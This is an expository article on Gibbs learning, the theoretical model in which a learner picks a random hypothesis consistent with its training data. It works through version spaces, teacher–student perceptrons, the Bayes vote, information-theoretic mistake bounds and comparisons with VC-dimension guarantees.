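# Gibbs learning: how well a randomly chosen hypothesis that fits the training data generalises

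## Training error, consistent hypotheses and the random choice among them

Gibbs learning is a theoretical model of machine learning in which the learner picks at random from the many rules that fit its training data equally well. Physicists and computer scientists developed it between about 1987 and 1992 to find out how many examples a learning system typically needs before it handles new cases well. Random choice helps because its average error can often be calculated. The model is still in use, and *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron* (Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a classifier built from a quantum circuit.

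### Many lines fit the same points

In supervised learning, a learner receives m training examples, each an input (a list of numbers) with a label, here +1 or −1. It then chooses a rule for labelling further inputs from the same source. Each candidate rule is called a hypothesis. For example, if the inputs are points on a sheet of paper and the learner uses a straight line to separate the points marked + from those marked −, every line it could draw is a hypothesis.

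The training error of a hypothesis, which statisticians also call the empirical risk, is the share of the training examples that it gets wrong. Its risk, which physicists usually call the generalisation error, is the probability that it errs on a new example from the same source. A learner can compute the training error but not the risk, since it has only a sample from the source. The standard method is therefore empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses a hypothesis with the lowest training error. All the hypotheses that reach this minimum form the ERM set. If the minimum is zero, every member agrees with every training example. The ERM set is then also called the version space, and an algorithm that always returns one of its members is a consistent learner.

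ERM has no rule for breaking ties, and ties are normal. If a gap separates the two groups of points, infinitely many lines pass through it, and their risks can differ a good deal.

For example, suppose the hypotheses are lines through the centre of the page, each described by the arrow perpendicular to it that points to its + side. The true arrow points to 0°, and inputs are equally likely to come from every direction. The learner sees two examples, at 80° and −40°, both labelled +1. An arrow labels a point +1 when their directions are less than 90° apart, so the arrows that fit both examples, which make up the version space, are those between −10° and 50°. An arrow θ degrees from the true one disagrees with it in two opposite wedges of θ degrees each, so its risk is 2θ/360, or θ/180. The risk in the version space therefore ranges from 0 to 50/180, or about 0.28, though all of its arrows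 fit the training data equally well.

### The Gibbs learner

Since ERM has no tie-breaking rule, one can prove a result that holds for every member of the ERM set, including the worst. Gibbs learning instead assumes that all members are equally likely to be picked. In the example, the average distance from the true arrow over the arc from −10° to 50° is 21.7°, so a random pick has an expected risk of 0.12, less than half the risk of the worst pick.

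"Equally likely" has a clear meaning for a finite list of hypotheses, but for a continuum it depends on a chosen distribution, called the reference measure or prior. The figure of 0.12 assumes equal weight for every degree of arc. Giving equal weight to equal steps in the ratio of an arrow's vertical to horizontal component would put more weight on the steep arrows and change the figure to 0.14, even though the hypotheses and data are the same.

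In general terms, let μ be the reference measure, D a training set, E the ERM set for D, and r(h) the risk of hypothesis h. The Gibbs learner returns a hypothesis from a region A of hypothesis space with probability

μ(A ∩ E) / μ(E),

which is the reference measure cut down to the ERM set and rescaled to add up to one. (The formula needs E to have positive measure, as it does in the examples here.) Two averages then give its expected risk. The average of r(h) over E, weighted by μ, is the expected risk for one particular training set. Belcher, Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2022), in *Generalisation and the Risk-Entropy Curve*, call it the Gibbs risk. Averaging the Gibbs risk over all training sets of size m, each with its own ERM set, gives a figure that no longer depends on which examples happened to turn up.

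For arrows on a page, both averages can be calculated by hand. Each example rules out all arrows beyond a boundary line, and the version space stretches from the true arrow to the nearest boundary on either side. The m random boundaries and the true arrow divide a half-turn into m + 1 pieces of equal expected size. The version space consists of the two pieces next to the true arrow, so its expected width is 360/(m + 1) degrees. The true arrow is equally likely to lie anywhere within it, and two random points on an arc are on average a third of its width apart. The expected Gibbs risk is therefore 2/(3(m + 1)) for any m of at least one. For two examples that is 0.22. The pair at 80° and −40° did better than average, leaving an arc of 60° where two random examples leave 120° on average.

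The same reasoning gives 3/(2(m + 1)) for the worst member of the version space, which is 2.25 times as much at every sample size. This constant factor is modest, but the gap can be much wider when hypotheses have many parameters. Belcher and colleagues observe that the expected Gibbs risk can be small even when some weights that fit the data have a risk near 1/2, the level of guessing, provided that low-risk weights fill a far larger share of the ERM set. In that case, a guarantee for the worst member would be useless.

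### The perceptron and its teacher

Most exact results about Gibbs learning concern the perceptron, the simplest neural network. It has p weights, one for each input number. To classify an input, it multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and outputs the sign of the sum, sign(w·x), where w is the list of weights and x is the input. We can picture w as an arrow in p dimensions. The perceptron gives the label +1 to everything on the arrow's side of the flat surface at right angles to it. The arrows on the page were perceptrons with p = 2. Doubling all the weights changes no output, so only the direction of w matters. Fixing the length of w makes each hypothesis a point on a sphere, and the usual reference measure is uniform over that sphere.

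Engel and Van den Broeck's standard textbook on this approach, *Statistical Mechanics of Learning*, starts with a 20-input perceptron that must determine which of two ten-digit binary numbers is larger. Weights of 512, 256, 128 and so on down to 1 for the left-hand number's digits, and the negatives of these for the right-hand number's, solve the task perfectly, but the learner does not know them. Engel and Van den Broeck started from random weights, trained the perceptron on randomly chosen pairs until it classified them all correctly, and then counted its mistakes on all 2²⁰ (about a million) possible inputs, averaging the results over 1,000 training sets. A few hundred examples were enough to make the risk low.

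The weights show why so few examples suffice. Training fixed the proportions among the weights for the leading digits first, because those digits decide most comparisons. A perceptron with the right weights for the first three digits of each number already answers 15 out of 16 inputs correctly. The last digits rarely affect the answer, so few examples carry information about their weights. Perceptrons that fit the training data can therefore differ freely in those weights with very little increase in risk.

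Such an experiment has a known right answer, and theorists build one into their models too. In the teacher–student set-up, one perceptron with fixed weights w*, the teacher, labels random inputs. A second perceptron, the student, receives the labelled inputs but not w*. Since teacher and student have the same architecture, some setting of the student's weights has zero risk. Such a problem is called realisable, and its version space is never empty. The set-up became established as physicists turned from arbitrary labels to rules that a student could learn. Györgyi and Tishby (1989), in *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule*, contrast the earlier work on "randomly defined rules" with their own deterministic rule, which is represented by a "reference perceptron".

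The great convenience of the set-up is that the student's risk depends on a single number. Call the angle between w and w* θ, now measured in radians. Both outputs depend only on how the input lines up with these two arrows, so one can project the input onto the plane that contains them both and ignore everything else about it. If the source of inputs is spherically symmetric, meaning that it favours no direction in space, then the projection is equally likely to point anywhere in this plane. What remains is the picture on the page. Student and teacher disagree inside two opposite wedges of angle θ each, out of a full turn of 2π, and the risk is

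r = 2θ/2π = θ/π = arccos(R)/π,

where R, the overlap, is the cosine of θ. A student at right angles to the teacher has R = 0 and a risk of 1/2. An overlap of 0.9 still means a risk of 0.14, and even 0.99 leaves 0.045, because near R = 1 the angle shrinks only as the square root of 1 − R.

The formula can also hold without spherical symmetry. Biehl (2021), in *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited*, derives it for inputs whose components are independent, with mean zero and variance one. When p is large, the weighted sums that student and teacher compute have many independent terms, so the central limit theorem makes them jointly Gaussian, with correlation R. The two signs then differ with probability arccos(R)/π. This works for inputs whose components are each +1 or −1, as long as a few weights don't dominate the sums.

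Real data are rarely this unstructured. Biehl regards the assumption as a worst case "in a sense", since real inputs tend to cluster by class. In the basic model, the labels carry all the information about the rule, and no sparsely populated region marks the boundary between classes. The model's learning curves are therefore poor predictions of how learning will go on a particular dataset, and they may well be too pessimistic.

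The teacher–student set-up also gives the Gibbs learner a Bayesian interpretation if the teacher is itself drawn at random from the reference measure. The training labels then have probability one under weights that reproduce all of them and probability zero under any others, so Bayes' rule simply restricts the prior to the version space. As Benatti and colleagues point out, the teacher, given the training set, therefore has the same distribution as the Gibbs student.

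Even so, a typical consistent hypothesis need not be a good one. Benatti and colleagues study a perceptron whose output alternates between +1 and −1 as the weighted sum grows, like a square wave. They calculate, for very large p, how the Gibbs student's risk depends on the load α = m/p, the number of examples per weight. When the wave is fast enough, the risk falls abruptly. At one such frequency, it stays at 0.49999 until the load reaches 3.21, then drops to 0.19. Just before the drop, a random student classifies all the training examples correctly but has learned almost nothing about the teacher. How well a random choice does depends on how many of the consistent hypotheses are good, which varies between problems.

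### Where the name comes from

The name comes from physics. At temperature T, a physical system in equilibrium is in a state of energy H with probability proportional to exp(−H/T), in suitable units. This is the Gibbs distribution, named after the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs. Physicists applied it to learning by treating the weights of a network as the state and the number of training errors as the energy. In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) assume that training with some randomness leads to a Gibbs distribution over networks. A hypothesis that makes k more errors than the best ones has exp(−k/T) times their probability density. As T falls towards zero, this factor vanishes for every k above zero, leaving the reference measure on the ERM set. This limit explains the historical label "zero temperature Gibbs Learning", which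 Ariosto (2025) gives in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*.

Computer scientists shortened the name to "the Gibbs algorithm". In *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning*, first presented at a workshop in 1991, Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994) describe it as the zero-temperature limit of a learning algorithm that physicists had studied since 1987. They take the name from *Calculation of the Learning Curve of Bayes Optimal Classification Algorithm* (Opper and Haussler, 1991), whose abstract uses the term "canonical stochastic learning algorithm". "Canonical" probably refers to the canonical ensemble of physics, a collection of states that follows the Gibbs distribution.

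Gibbs sampling is different from Gibbs learning, although both are named after the same man. Gibbs sampling is a computational method for drawing from a complicated distribution over many variables. It redraws one variable at a time from that variable's distribution given the current values of all the others. One could try to use it to draw the Gibbs learner's hypothesis, but the definition of Gibbs learning specifies only the hypothesis's distribution, not how to draw from it.

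### Why study a random consistent hypothesis

Haussler and colleagues were responding to people who used machine learning and often said that the sample sizes required by existing theory were far too pessimistic. That theory relied on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how rich a set of hypotheses is. Its bounds hold for the hardest rule in the set, the hardest source of inputs and every consistent learner, including one that always finds the consistent hypothesis with the highest risk. Haussler and colleagues thought such an algorithm was unlikely to occur in practice, and wrote that a reasonable one should manage to find an "average" consistent hypothesis. They therefore dropped the requirement that every consistent hypothesis be good, and analysed the algorithm whose risk is by definition the average over the version space.

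They argued that this was plausible but did not measure how practical algorithms choose. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2019), in *Rethinking Generalisation*, later made the same argument and stated its condition explicitly. They argue that it is too strict to require training to rule out every high-risk hypothesis, because if the vast majority of the ERM set has low risk, a learner will very probably end up with a low-risk hypothesis, "provided there is no bias towards choosing high-risk machines". An algorithm could do much worse than the Gibbs learner if it favoured high-risk hypotheses, or better if it favoured low-risk ones. Engel and Van den Broeck (2001), in *A Choice of Learning Rules*, consider the random choice well suited to general theory but "hardly the best choice" for a concrete problem, where other rules are often more direct and may also perform better.

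## How the expected error follows from the shrinking of the version space

Each new labelled example removes from the version space the hypotheses that misclassify it. The fraction removed equals the probability that a Gibbs learner that chose its hypothesis before seeing the label would have predicted it wrongly. Haussler and colleagues based their analysis on this observation, which lets the expected risk be expressed in terms of the version space's volume and related to the information in the labels.

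### What one more example removes

Let Vₘ be the measure, under μ, of the version space after m examples, with V₀ = 1 at the start. The volume ratio

χ = Vₘ₊₁/Vₘ

is the fraction of the version space that survives the next example. Suppose the Gibbs learner draws a hypothesis after m examples and uses it to predict the next label. The prediction is right exactly when the hypothesis is one of the survivors. This has probability χ, because the learner draws in proportion to μ, so the learner errs with probability 1 − χ.

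A problem with a single weight illustrates this. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each hypothesis is a threshold w in the same range, which labels an input x as +1 if x ≥ w and as −1 otherwise. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by Committee*, call this problem "high-low", after the guessing game. The version space is the interval between the largest input labelled −1 and the smallest labelled +1, and V is its length if the reference measure is uniform. In this example, the teacher's threshold is 0.37 and the learner draws a new hypothesis before every prediction.

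| Input | Label | Interval left | χ | Chance of error, 1 − χ | Information, −log₂ χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | +1 | 0 to 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.69 bits |
| 0.20 | −1 | 0.20 to 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.56 bits |
| 0.85 | +1 | 0.20 to 0.62 | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 0.45 | +1 | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.75 bits |

The input 0.85 lies outside the interval, so all the remaining thresholds label it correctly and none of them goes. Over the four predictions the learner expects about 1.1 mistakes. (The last column matters further on, where information comes in.)

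### Why teacher and learner can change places

The formula 1 − χ holds for any teacher, but the learner can't evaluate it in advance because χ depends on a label it has not seen. It does have the split of the version space, in which a fraction q labels the new input +1 and the remaining 1 − q labels it −1. Calculating the expected error from this split also requires the probability of each label.

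Suppose that the teacher is itself a random draw from μ. Given the training labels, it then has the same distribution as the learner's hypothesis, so its next label is +1 with probability q. In that case χ = q and the learner errs with probability 1 − q. With probability 1 − q the label is −1, which makes χ = 1 − q, and the learner errs with probability q. The two cases add up to 2q(1 − q). Since χ is either q or 1 − q, the product χ(1 − χ) equals q(1 − q) either way, and averaging over teachers gives

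expected error = E[1 − χ] = E[2χ(1 − χ)].

The two expressions agree on average but not in each individual case. Before the first label in the table is known, the learner's chance of error on the input 0.62 is 2 × 0.62 × 0.38, or 0.47. Once the label is known to be +1, the more likely label, the chance of error is 0.38.

In the teacher–student set-up, this match between teacher and learner followed from Bayes' rule. Barbier (2019) proves it for a much more general setting in *Overlap matrix concentration in optimal Bayesian inference*. The proof uses the fact that drawing a teacher and then its labels gives the same joint distribution as drawing the labels first and then a teacher from those that fit them. Replacing the teacher with another independent draw from the version space therefore leaves every average unchanged.

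Physicists call this the Nishimori identity, although Barbier remarks that the name properly belongs to a result about models with an additional symmetry. The identity holds under a strict condition, which *Statistical physics of inference* (2015) describes as the teacher giving the student both the correct prior and the correct account of how the data arise from the hidden rule. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) extends the identity beyond simple rules to multi-layer networks, again replacing the teacher's weights with a second random sample.

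Two Gibbs learners that draw independently from the same version space therefore disagree with each other as often as either disagrees with the teacher. Their rate of disagreement on unlabelled inputs thus estimates their expected risk without test labels. Freund, Seung and colleagues, in *Information, prediction, and query by committee*, use this fact to analyse a learner that sees a stream of unlabelled inputs and asks for a label only when two such draws disagree. Long waits between disagreements mean the risk is already small. They prove that if the VC dimension is finite and each requested label yields at least some fixed amount of information on average, the risk falls exponentially with the number of labels.

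### Letting the version space vote

The Bayes vote uses the whole version space instead of a single hypothesis. It predicts the label with the larger share of the version space, by measure, and tosses a coin if the shares are equal. When the teacher is drawn from μ, the vote errs if the teacher is in the minority, so its expected error is E[min(χ, 1 − χ)]. No other prediction method has a lower expected error, because the next label is +1 with probability q given the training data, and the best guess is the more likely label.

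The Gibbs learner comes within a factor of two of this optimum. Write s for the minority's share of the version space on a given input. The vote errs with probability s and the Gibbs learner with probability 2s(1 − s). Since s is at most 1/2, the factor 1 − s lies between 1/2 and 1, and therefore

s ≤ 2s(1 − s) ≤ 2s.

Averaged over inputs and teachers, the Gibbs error is at least the Bayes error and at most twice it. When only a small minority of the version space disagrees with the rest about an input's label, the Gibbs learner errs either because the teacher is in that minority or because its own hypothesis is, and these are equally likely. The Bayes majority vote errs only in the first case, so its error is about half as large. When the version space splits evenly, both methods are guessing.

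The ratio tends to fall between these extremes because the inputs that still cause errors split the version space in different proportions. For random thresholds it is 4/3, as the calculation below shows. *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, gives a ratio of √2 for perceptrons with many examples per weight.

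A drawback of the vote is that its rule may not be one of the hypotheses, whereas the Gibbs learner always returns one of them. For example, if three hypotheses on three inputs each label a different input +1 and the other two −1, their majority labels all three inputs −1, which none of the hypotheses does.

Choosing the single most probable hypothesis also returns a member of the version space, but Haussler and colleagues warn that it may predict badly. Suppose one hypothesis has a weight of 0.02 and labels the next input −1, while 98 others have a weight of 0.01 each and label it +1. Choosing the first hypothesis maximises the chance of identifying the teacher exactly, but that chance is only 2%. Its prediction is wrong with probability 0.98, compared with 0.02 for the vote and about 0.039 for the Gibbs learner.

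### At most half a mistake per bit of information

Information theory measures what a label reveals by how improbable it was. A label that leaves a fraction χ of the version space carries −log₂ χ bits, so halving the version space yields one bit. Before the label arrives, and again with a teacher from μ, the expected amount is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q),

the binary entropy of the split. It is one bit for an even split and zero if all the remaining hypotheses agree.

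The Gibbs learner's error on the same input is 2q(1 − q), and this is never more than half of H(q). To see why, put t = 2q − 1, so that 4q(1 − q) = 1 − t². The entropy has the expansion

H(q) = 1 − (t²/2 + t⁴/12 + t⁶/30 + …)/ln 2.

At t = 1 the entropy is zero, so the coefficients 1/2, 1/12, 1/30 and so on must add up to ln 2. As t lies between −1 and 1, none of the powers exceeds t², and the bracket is at most t² ln 2. Hence H(q) ≥ 1 − t² = 4q(1 − q), and after averaging,

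Gibbs error ≤ ½ × expected information in bits.

A learner must therefore be predicting well when the labels carry little new information. The average information also sets a lower bound on the expected error. The vote's error s satisfies H(s) = H(q), and because H is concave, the average of s can't be smaller than the value at which H equals the average information. If the next label carries 0.1 bits on average, for example, both the vote and the Gibbs learner have an expected error between 0.013 and 0.05. Haussler and colleagues show that the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound grows only logarithmically as the information shrinks.

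The information bound is most useful when summed over a whole sequence, because information, unlike error, is additive. Each label contributes log₂ Vₘ − log₂ Vₘ₊₁, and the intermediate terms cancel, leaving −log₂ Vₘ. The last column of the table sums to 2 bits, which matches the interval's shrinking to a quarter of its original length.

To average this total over teachers, sort the hypotheses into cells, with two hypotheses in the same cell if they give the same labels to all m inputs. The version space is whichever cell contains the teacher. The teacher lands in cell c with probability μ(c), and then −log₂ Vₘ = −log₂ μ(c). The expected total is therefore −Σ μ(c) log₂ μ(c), which is the entropy of the partition that the inputs induce on the hypotheses, and

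expected mistakes in the first m predictions ≤ ½ × entropy of the partition.

N hypotheses form at most N cells, so the entropy of the cells is at most log₂ N. A Gibbs learner with a million hypotheses is therefore expected to make fewer than ten mistakes in total, however long the sequence. The argument works for any fixed sequence of inputs, so the inputs need not be random.

Averaging over teachers matters. In the table, the expected number of mistakes was 1.1, slightly more than half of the 2 bits, because the teacher was fixed at 0.37. Including other teachers would have lowered the average.

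When the inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution, the cumulative bound also limits the expected error of each prediction. On average, two labels together carry no more information than the sum of what each carries alone, so with the inputs in random order, a later label can't be more informative on average than an earlier one. From this, Haussler and colleagues conclude that the expected error on the m-th prediction is at most the expected entropy of the partition divided by 2m. In the example with a million hypotheses, the thousandth prediction is wrong less than 1% of the time.

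These bounds concern the next input in the sequence, so they apply to the risk only if that input comes from the same source as the test inputs. A learner that chooses its own inputs can gain as much information as possible from each label and still have a high risk. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) gives an example with two thresholds, each responsible for half of the inputs. The version space is a rectangle, and the risk of a randomly chosen hypothesis is a sixth of the sum of its two sides. A learner that always asks about the midpoint of the first threshold's interval gains one bit per label and halves the rectangle each time. But the other side keeps its length of 1, so the risk never falls below 1/6.

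### Random thresholds, worked in full

For a single threshold, all the averages can be computed exactly. Let the teacher's threshold and the inputs be independent and uniform on [0,1]. The version space is then an interval, and we write L for its length after m examples. The next input falls outside this interval with probability 1 − L, in which case every hypothesis in the version space classifies it correctly. Otherwise it cuts the interval at a uniformly random point, so q is uniform between 0 and 1.

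The average of 2q(1 − q) over q is 1/3, so the Gibbs learner's expected risk is L/3. The average of min(q, 1 − q) is 1/4, so the Bayes vote's expected risk is L/4. In this case the vote is equivalent to a single hypothesis, the threshold at the midpoint of the interval. The worst consistent threshold is the end of the interval farther from the teacher, at an average distance of 3L/4.

The average of L comes from the same argument as for the arrows on a page. The m inputs and the teacher's threshold cut [0,1] into m + 2 pieces of equal expected length. The version space consists of the two pieces on either side of the teacher's threshold, so the expected value of L is 2/(m + 2).

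| Threshold chosen | Expected risk after m examples | m = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint (Bayes vote) | 1/(2(m + 2)) | 0.050 |
| Random (Gibbs) | 2/(3(m + 2)) | 0.067 |
| Worst consistent | 3/(2(m + 2)) | 0.150 |

The worst threshold again has 2.25 times the risk of a random one. These formulas have m + 2 where those for the arrows had m + 1, because the interval has two ends, while directions form a circle.

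These figures also allow a check on the cumulative bound. The first eight predictions follow 0, 1, …, 7 examples, so the expected number of mistakes is

(2/3)(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/9) = (2/3)(1.829) ≈ 1.22.

The average of H(q) over a uniform q is 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits, so the next label carries 0.72L bits on average. Substituting the expected lengths and summing gives 1.829/ln 2, or 2.64 bits, for the entropy of the partition. The bound is half of this, 1.32. It exceeds the true figure by 8% for every m, because both sums contain the same series. This is tight for an argument that uses nothing specific to thresholds until its last step.

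### When the teacher comes from somewhere else

A real rule is not drawn from a distribution that the learner chose. Let P now be the learner's reference measure and Q the distribution from which teachers come. The error probability is still 1 − χ, with volumes measured under P, because this result does not depend on where the teacher comes from. The step to 2χ(1 − χ) fails because q is no longer the probability that the teacher's label is +1.

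This mismatch can greatly increase the error. Suppose 90% of the version space labels an input +1, but teachers drawn from Q always label it −1. The Gibbs learner would err on this input with probability 0.18 under a matched measure, but here it errs with probability 0.9. The Bayes vote, which is optimal under a matched measure, errs every time and so does worse than the Gibbs learner. Two Gibbs learners still disagree on only 18% of draws, so their agreement is no longer evidence that they are right.

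Only one direction of the factor-of-two relation holds in general. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026) recall in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* that, for any weighting of the hypotheses and any source of data, the vote's risk is at most twice the average risk of the hypotheses. This is because the vote errs only on inputs where at least half of the weight errs, and on those inputs a random pick errs at least half of the time. There is no comparable bound in the other direction. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) gives an extreme case where, on every input, hypotheses with slightly less than half of the weight err. The vote then makes no errors, while a random pick errs almost half of the time.

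The bound on total mistakes also survives, at a price. Haussler and colleagues replace the inequality for matched measures with a cruder one, 1 − χ ≤ −ln χ, which is true of any number χ between 0 and 1. Adding it up over the examples, they again get a sum that telescopes, so for any particular teacher the expected number of mistakes is at most −ln Vₘ. In the table this limit is −ln 0.25, or 1.39, against the 1.1 mistakes expected. Averaging over teachers from Q gives

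expected mistakes ≤ ln 2 × (entropy of the partition under Q + penalty),

where the penalty is Σ Q(c) log₂(Q(c)/P(c)), summed over the cells c of the partition. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q, a standard measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another. It is zero if P and Q give every cell the same weight, and it grows when P gives little weight to cells where teachers are common. Even with no penalty, the factor is ln 2, about 0.69, where the matched case had 1/2, because the cruder inequality makes no use of the match.

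The penalty is often small because it depends on the logarithm of the weights. If P spreads its weight equally over a million hypotheses, the expected total number of mistakes is at most ln 1,000,000, or 13.8, whichever hypothesis is the teacher. In the matched case, the bound was fewer than ten on average. If teachers always come from a region that has only a thousandth of P's weight, and P and Q agree on the relative weights within it, the penalty is at most 10 bits, which adds no more than 6.9 mistakes to the bound.

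A mismatch may do no harm. If the teacher's threshold in the high-low problem is always 0, while the learner keeps its uniform measure, the version space runs from 0 to the smallest input and has an expected length of 1/(m + 1). A random threshold and the midpoint then have the same expected risk, 1/(2(m + 1)). After eight examples this is 0.056, compared with 0.067 for the random threshold and 0.050 for the midpoint with a matched teacher.

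The bound becomes useless when P gives the teacher's cell a very small weight, because the penalty grows without limit as that weight shrinks, while the number of mistakes can't exceed the number of predictions. For such cases Haussler and colleagues use the VC dimension to bound the Gibbs learner's risk. This bound requires P to give some weight, however small, to every possible version space, but otherwise doesn't depend on P or Q.

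## What empirical risk minimisation guarantees, and what a random choice adds

A bound that holds for every ERM algorithm also holds for the Gibbs learner, whichever hypothesis it draws, because it always returns a member of the ERM set. The random choice can give a lower average risk. The size of the reduction depends on the hypotheses, the teacher and the source of inputs, and in some problems it is close to zero.

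### Counting hypotheses

Suppose the hypotheses form a finite set F with |F| members, including the teacher. A hypothesis with risk r labels each random training example correctly with probability 1 − r, so it survives m of them with probability (1 − r)ᵐ. The probability that at least one hypothesis with a risk above ε survives is at most the sum of the separate survival probabilities, which is at most

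|F|(1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ |F| e^(−εm).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the union bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every consistent hypothesis has a risk of at most

ln(|F|/δ)/m.

For 1,000 hypotheses, 100 examples and δ = 0.05, this is 0.099.

The same inequality bounds the expected risk of the worst consistent hypothesis. This expectation is the integral over ε of the probability that the worst risk exceeds ε. That probability is at most 1 for ε up to ln|F|/m and at most |F|e^(−εm) beyond it. These two ranges contribute at most ln|F|/m and 1/m to the integral, so the expected risk is at most (ln|F| + 1)/m, or 0.079 in the example.

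Haussler, Kearns and colleagues point out in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* that every step of this argument can be loose. It treats all hypotheses with a risk above ε as if their risk were exactly ε, but grouping hypotheses by risk can fix this. It also adds up probabilities as if no two bad hypotheses could survive together, although similar hypotheses usually do.

Thresholds show how much this second step can loosen the bound. Take 1,000 evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and 1, with uniform inputs. If a threshold to the right of the teacher's fits the training data, so do all those in between. A threshold on that side with a risk above ε can therefore fit only if the nearest such threshold does, which has a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. The same is true on the left, so the factor |F| falls from 1,000 to 2, and the bound falls from 0.099 to ln(2/δ)/m, or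 0.037. For a teacher picked at random, the formulas for a continuum of thresholds give an expected risk of about 0.015 for the worst consistent threshold and 0.0065 for a random one, and using a grid this fine barely changes these values.

### Counting labellings

If F is infinite, the union bound is infinite too. Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced the number of hypotheses with the number of ways the hypotheses can label a finite set of inputs. The VC dimension d is the largest number of inputs that the hypotheses can label in all 2ᵈ ways. Thresholds have d = 1, because no threshold labels the smaller of two inputs +1 and the larger −1. A perceptron with p weights has d = p. Once the number of inputs N exceeds d, the hypotheses can produce at most (eN/d)ᵈ of the 2ᴺ labellings, a bound that grows as a power of N rather than exponentially.

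To use this count, imagine drawing m + k examples and then choosing at random which m of them the learner trains on. A labelling with j errors among all m + k examples can survive training only if every one of those errors falls among the k examples left out. This has a probability of at most (k/(m + k))ʲ. A union bound over the labellings then limits how many errors any survivor can make on the k examples left out, and a new example is equivalent to a random one of these. With a suitable choice of k, the expected risk of any consistent learner comes to at most about

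(d/m) ln(m/d)

when m is much larger than d. This holds for every teacher and every source of inputs. For a perceptron with 100 weights and 10,000 examples the expression gives 0.046, though the full bound, with its lower-order terms, is about 0.08.

The bound is vacuous when there are fewer examples than the VC dimension. Haussler and colleagues cite experiments in which neural networks learned to recognise handwritten digits and characters well from considerably fewer examples than they had weights. They add that the bound may not apply to such experiments, since the usual training method, backpropagation, isn't equivalent to minimising the number of training errors.

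### Averaging over teachers

The logarithm disappears if the teacher is drawn from the learner's own reference measure. Haussler and colleagues proved that the Gibbs learner then errs on its m-th prediction with probability at most 2d/m, whatever the source of the inputs.

The proof uses a different learner, the one-inclusion graph algorithm of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth. For every teacher, this algorithm errs on the m-th prediction with probability at most d/m, so its average over teachers is also at most d/m. No method has a lower average than the Bayes vote, so the vote's average is at most d/m too. The Gibbs learner errs at most twice as often as the vote, which bounds its average by 2d/m.

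This result depends on averaging over teachers. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs and 1,001 hypotheses. One hypothesis labels every input −1, and each of the others labels a single input +1 and the rest −1. The VC dimension is 1, because no hypothesis labels two inputs +1. Suppose the teacher is the hypothesis that labels every input −1. After 5,000 examples, about seven inputs have not appeared. The version space then contains the teacher and about seven other hypotheses, one for each unseen input, each with a risk of 0.001. A random pick with equal weights has an expected risk of about 0.00085, which is hardly better than the worst pick and more than twice 2d/m, which is 0.0004.

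If the teacher is instead chosen at random from the 1,001 hypotheses, it almost certainly labels some input +1. That input probably appears among the 5,000 examples, and seeing it once eliminates every hypothesis but the teacher. The Gibbs learner's expected risk is then only about 0.00001.

The example also shows that a random consistent hypothesis is not the best choice in general if the teacher may be any member of the set. Here the one-inclusion graph algorithm guarantees an error of at most 0.0002 for all 1,001 teachers, about a quarter of the Gibbs learner's error when the teacher is the all-negative hypothesis. With more inputs, and a sample size that still leaves about seven of them unseen, the ratio between the two grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of inputs. The Gibbs learner is close to optimal only on average over teachers drawn from its own reference measure.

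### Three separate worst cases

Haussler and colleagues trace the pessimism of VC theory to three worst-case assumptions, about the teacher, the source of inputs and the consistent hypothesis. Gibbs learning by itself drops only the last. With the all-negative teacher, this lowered the expected risk by just 15%. Averaging over teachers produced the large improvement.

For perceptrons one can drop the assumptions in stages. The figures below are for 100 weights and 10,000 examples.

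| Consistent hypothesis | Teacher | Inputs | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Any | Any source | At most about 0.08 |
| Random | Random, from the reference measure | Any source | At most 0.02 |
| Random | Any | Uniform over the sphere | About 0.0062 |

The last row uses 0.62p/m, the value Haussler and colleagues give for perceptrons with many weights and far more examples than weights. This value holds for any teacher because the inputs and the reference measure are both spread evenly over all directions, so all teachers are equally hard to learn.

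Much of the drop from 0.02 to 0.0062 probably reflects slack in the general bound, because uniform inputs are not an easy source. The Bayes vote has an error of 0.44p/m on them, compared with about 0.5p/m for the worst combination of source and teachers that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth constructed for perceptrons. The easiest source produces the same input every time, so a single example is enough.

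A bound can also drop the assumption about inputs and keep the rest. *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses* (Abbara, Aubin and colleagues, 2019) analyses such a bound, which takes account of the actual source of the examples but limits the gap between risk and training error for all hypotheses at once. Its main term, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the hypotheses can fit labels chosen by coin tosses. It equals one minus twice the lowest training error they can reach on such labels, averaged over the tosses and the inputs. For perceptrons with Gaussian inputs, the paper proved that this term falls only as 1/√α as the load α grows. With a hundred times as many examples, the term becomes ten times smaller, while the Gibbs learner's risk, which falls as 1/α, becomes a hundred times smaller.

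Part of this difference arises because the bound also covers hypotheses that make training errors, and for these the training error is a noisier estimate of the risk. Still, Abbara and colleagues compare the bound with the teacher–student model and conclude that it does not describe typical behaviour.

### The worst perceptron in the version space

In the early 1990s, Engel, Van den Broeck and Fink calculated the highest risk in the version space, the set of perceptrons that classify every training example correctly. They also calculated the largest gap between training error and risk among all perceptrons. They used the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials. Haussler and colleagues wanted rigorous bounds and avoided this method because it exchanges the order of two limits, a step no one had rigorously justified.

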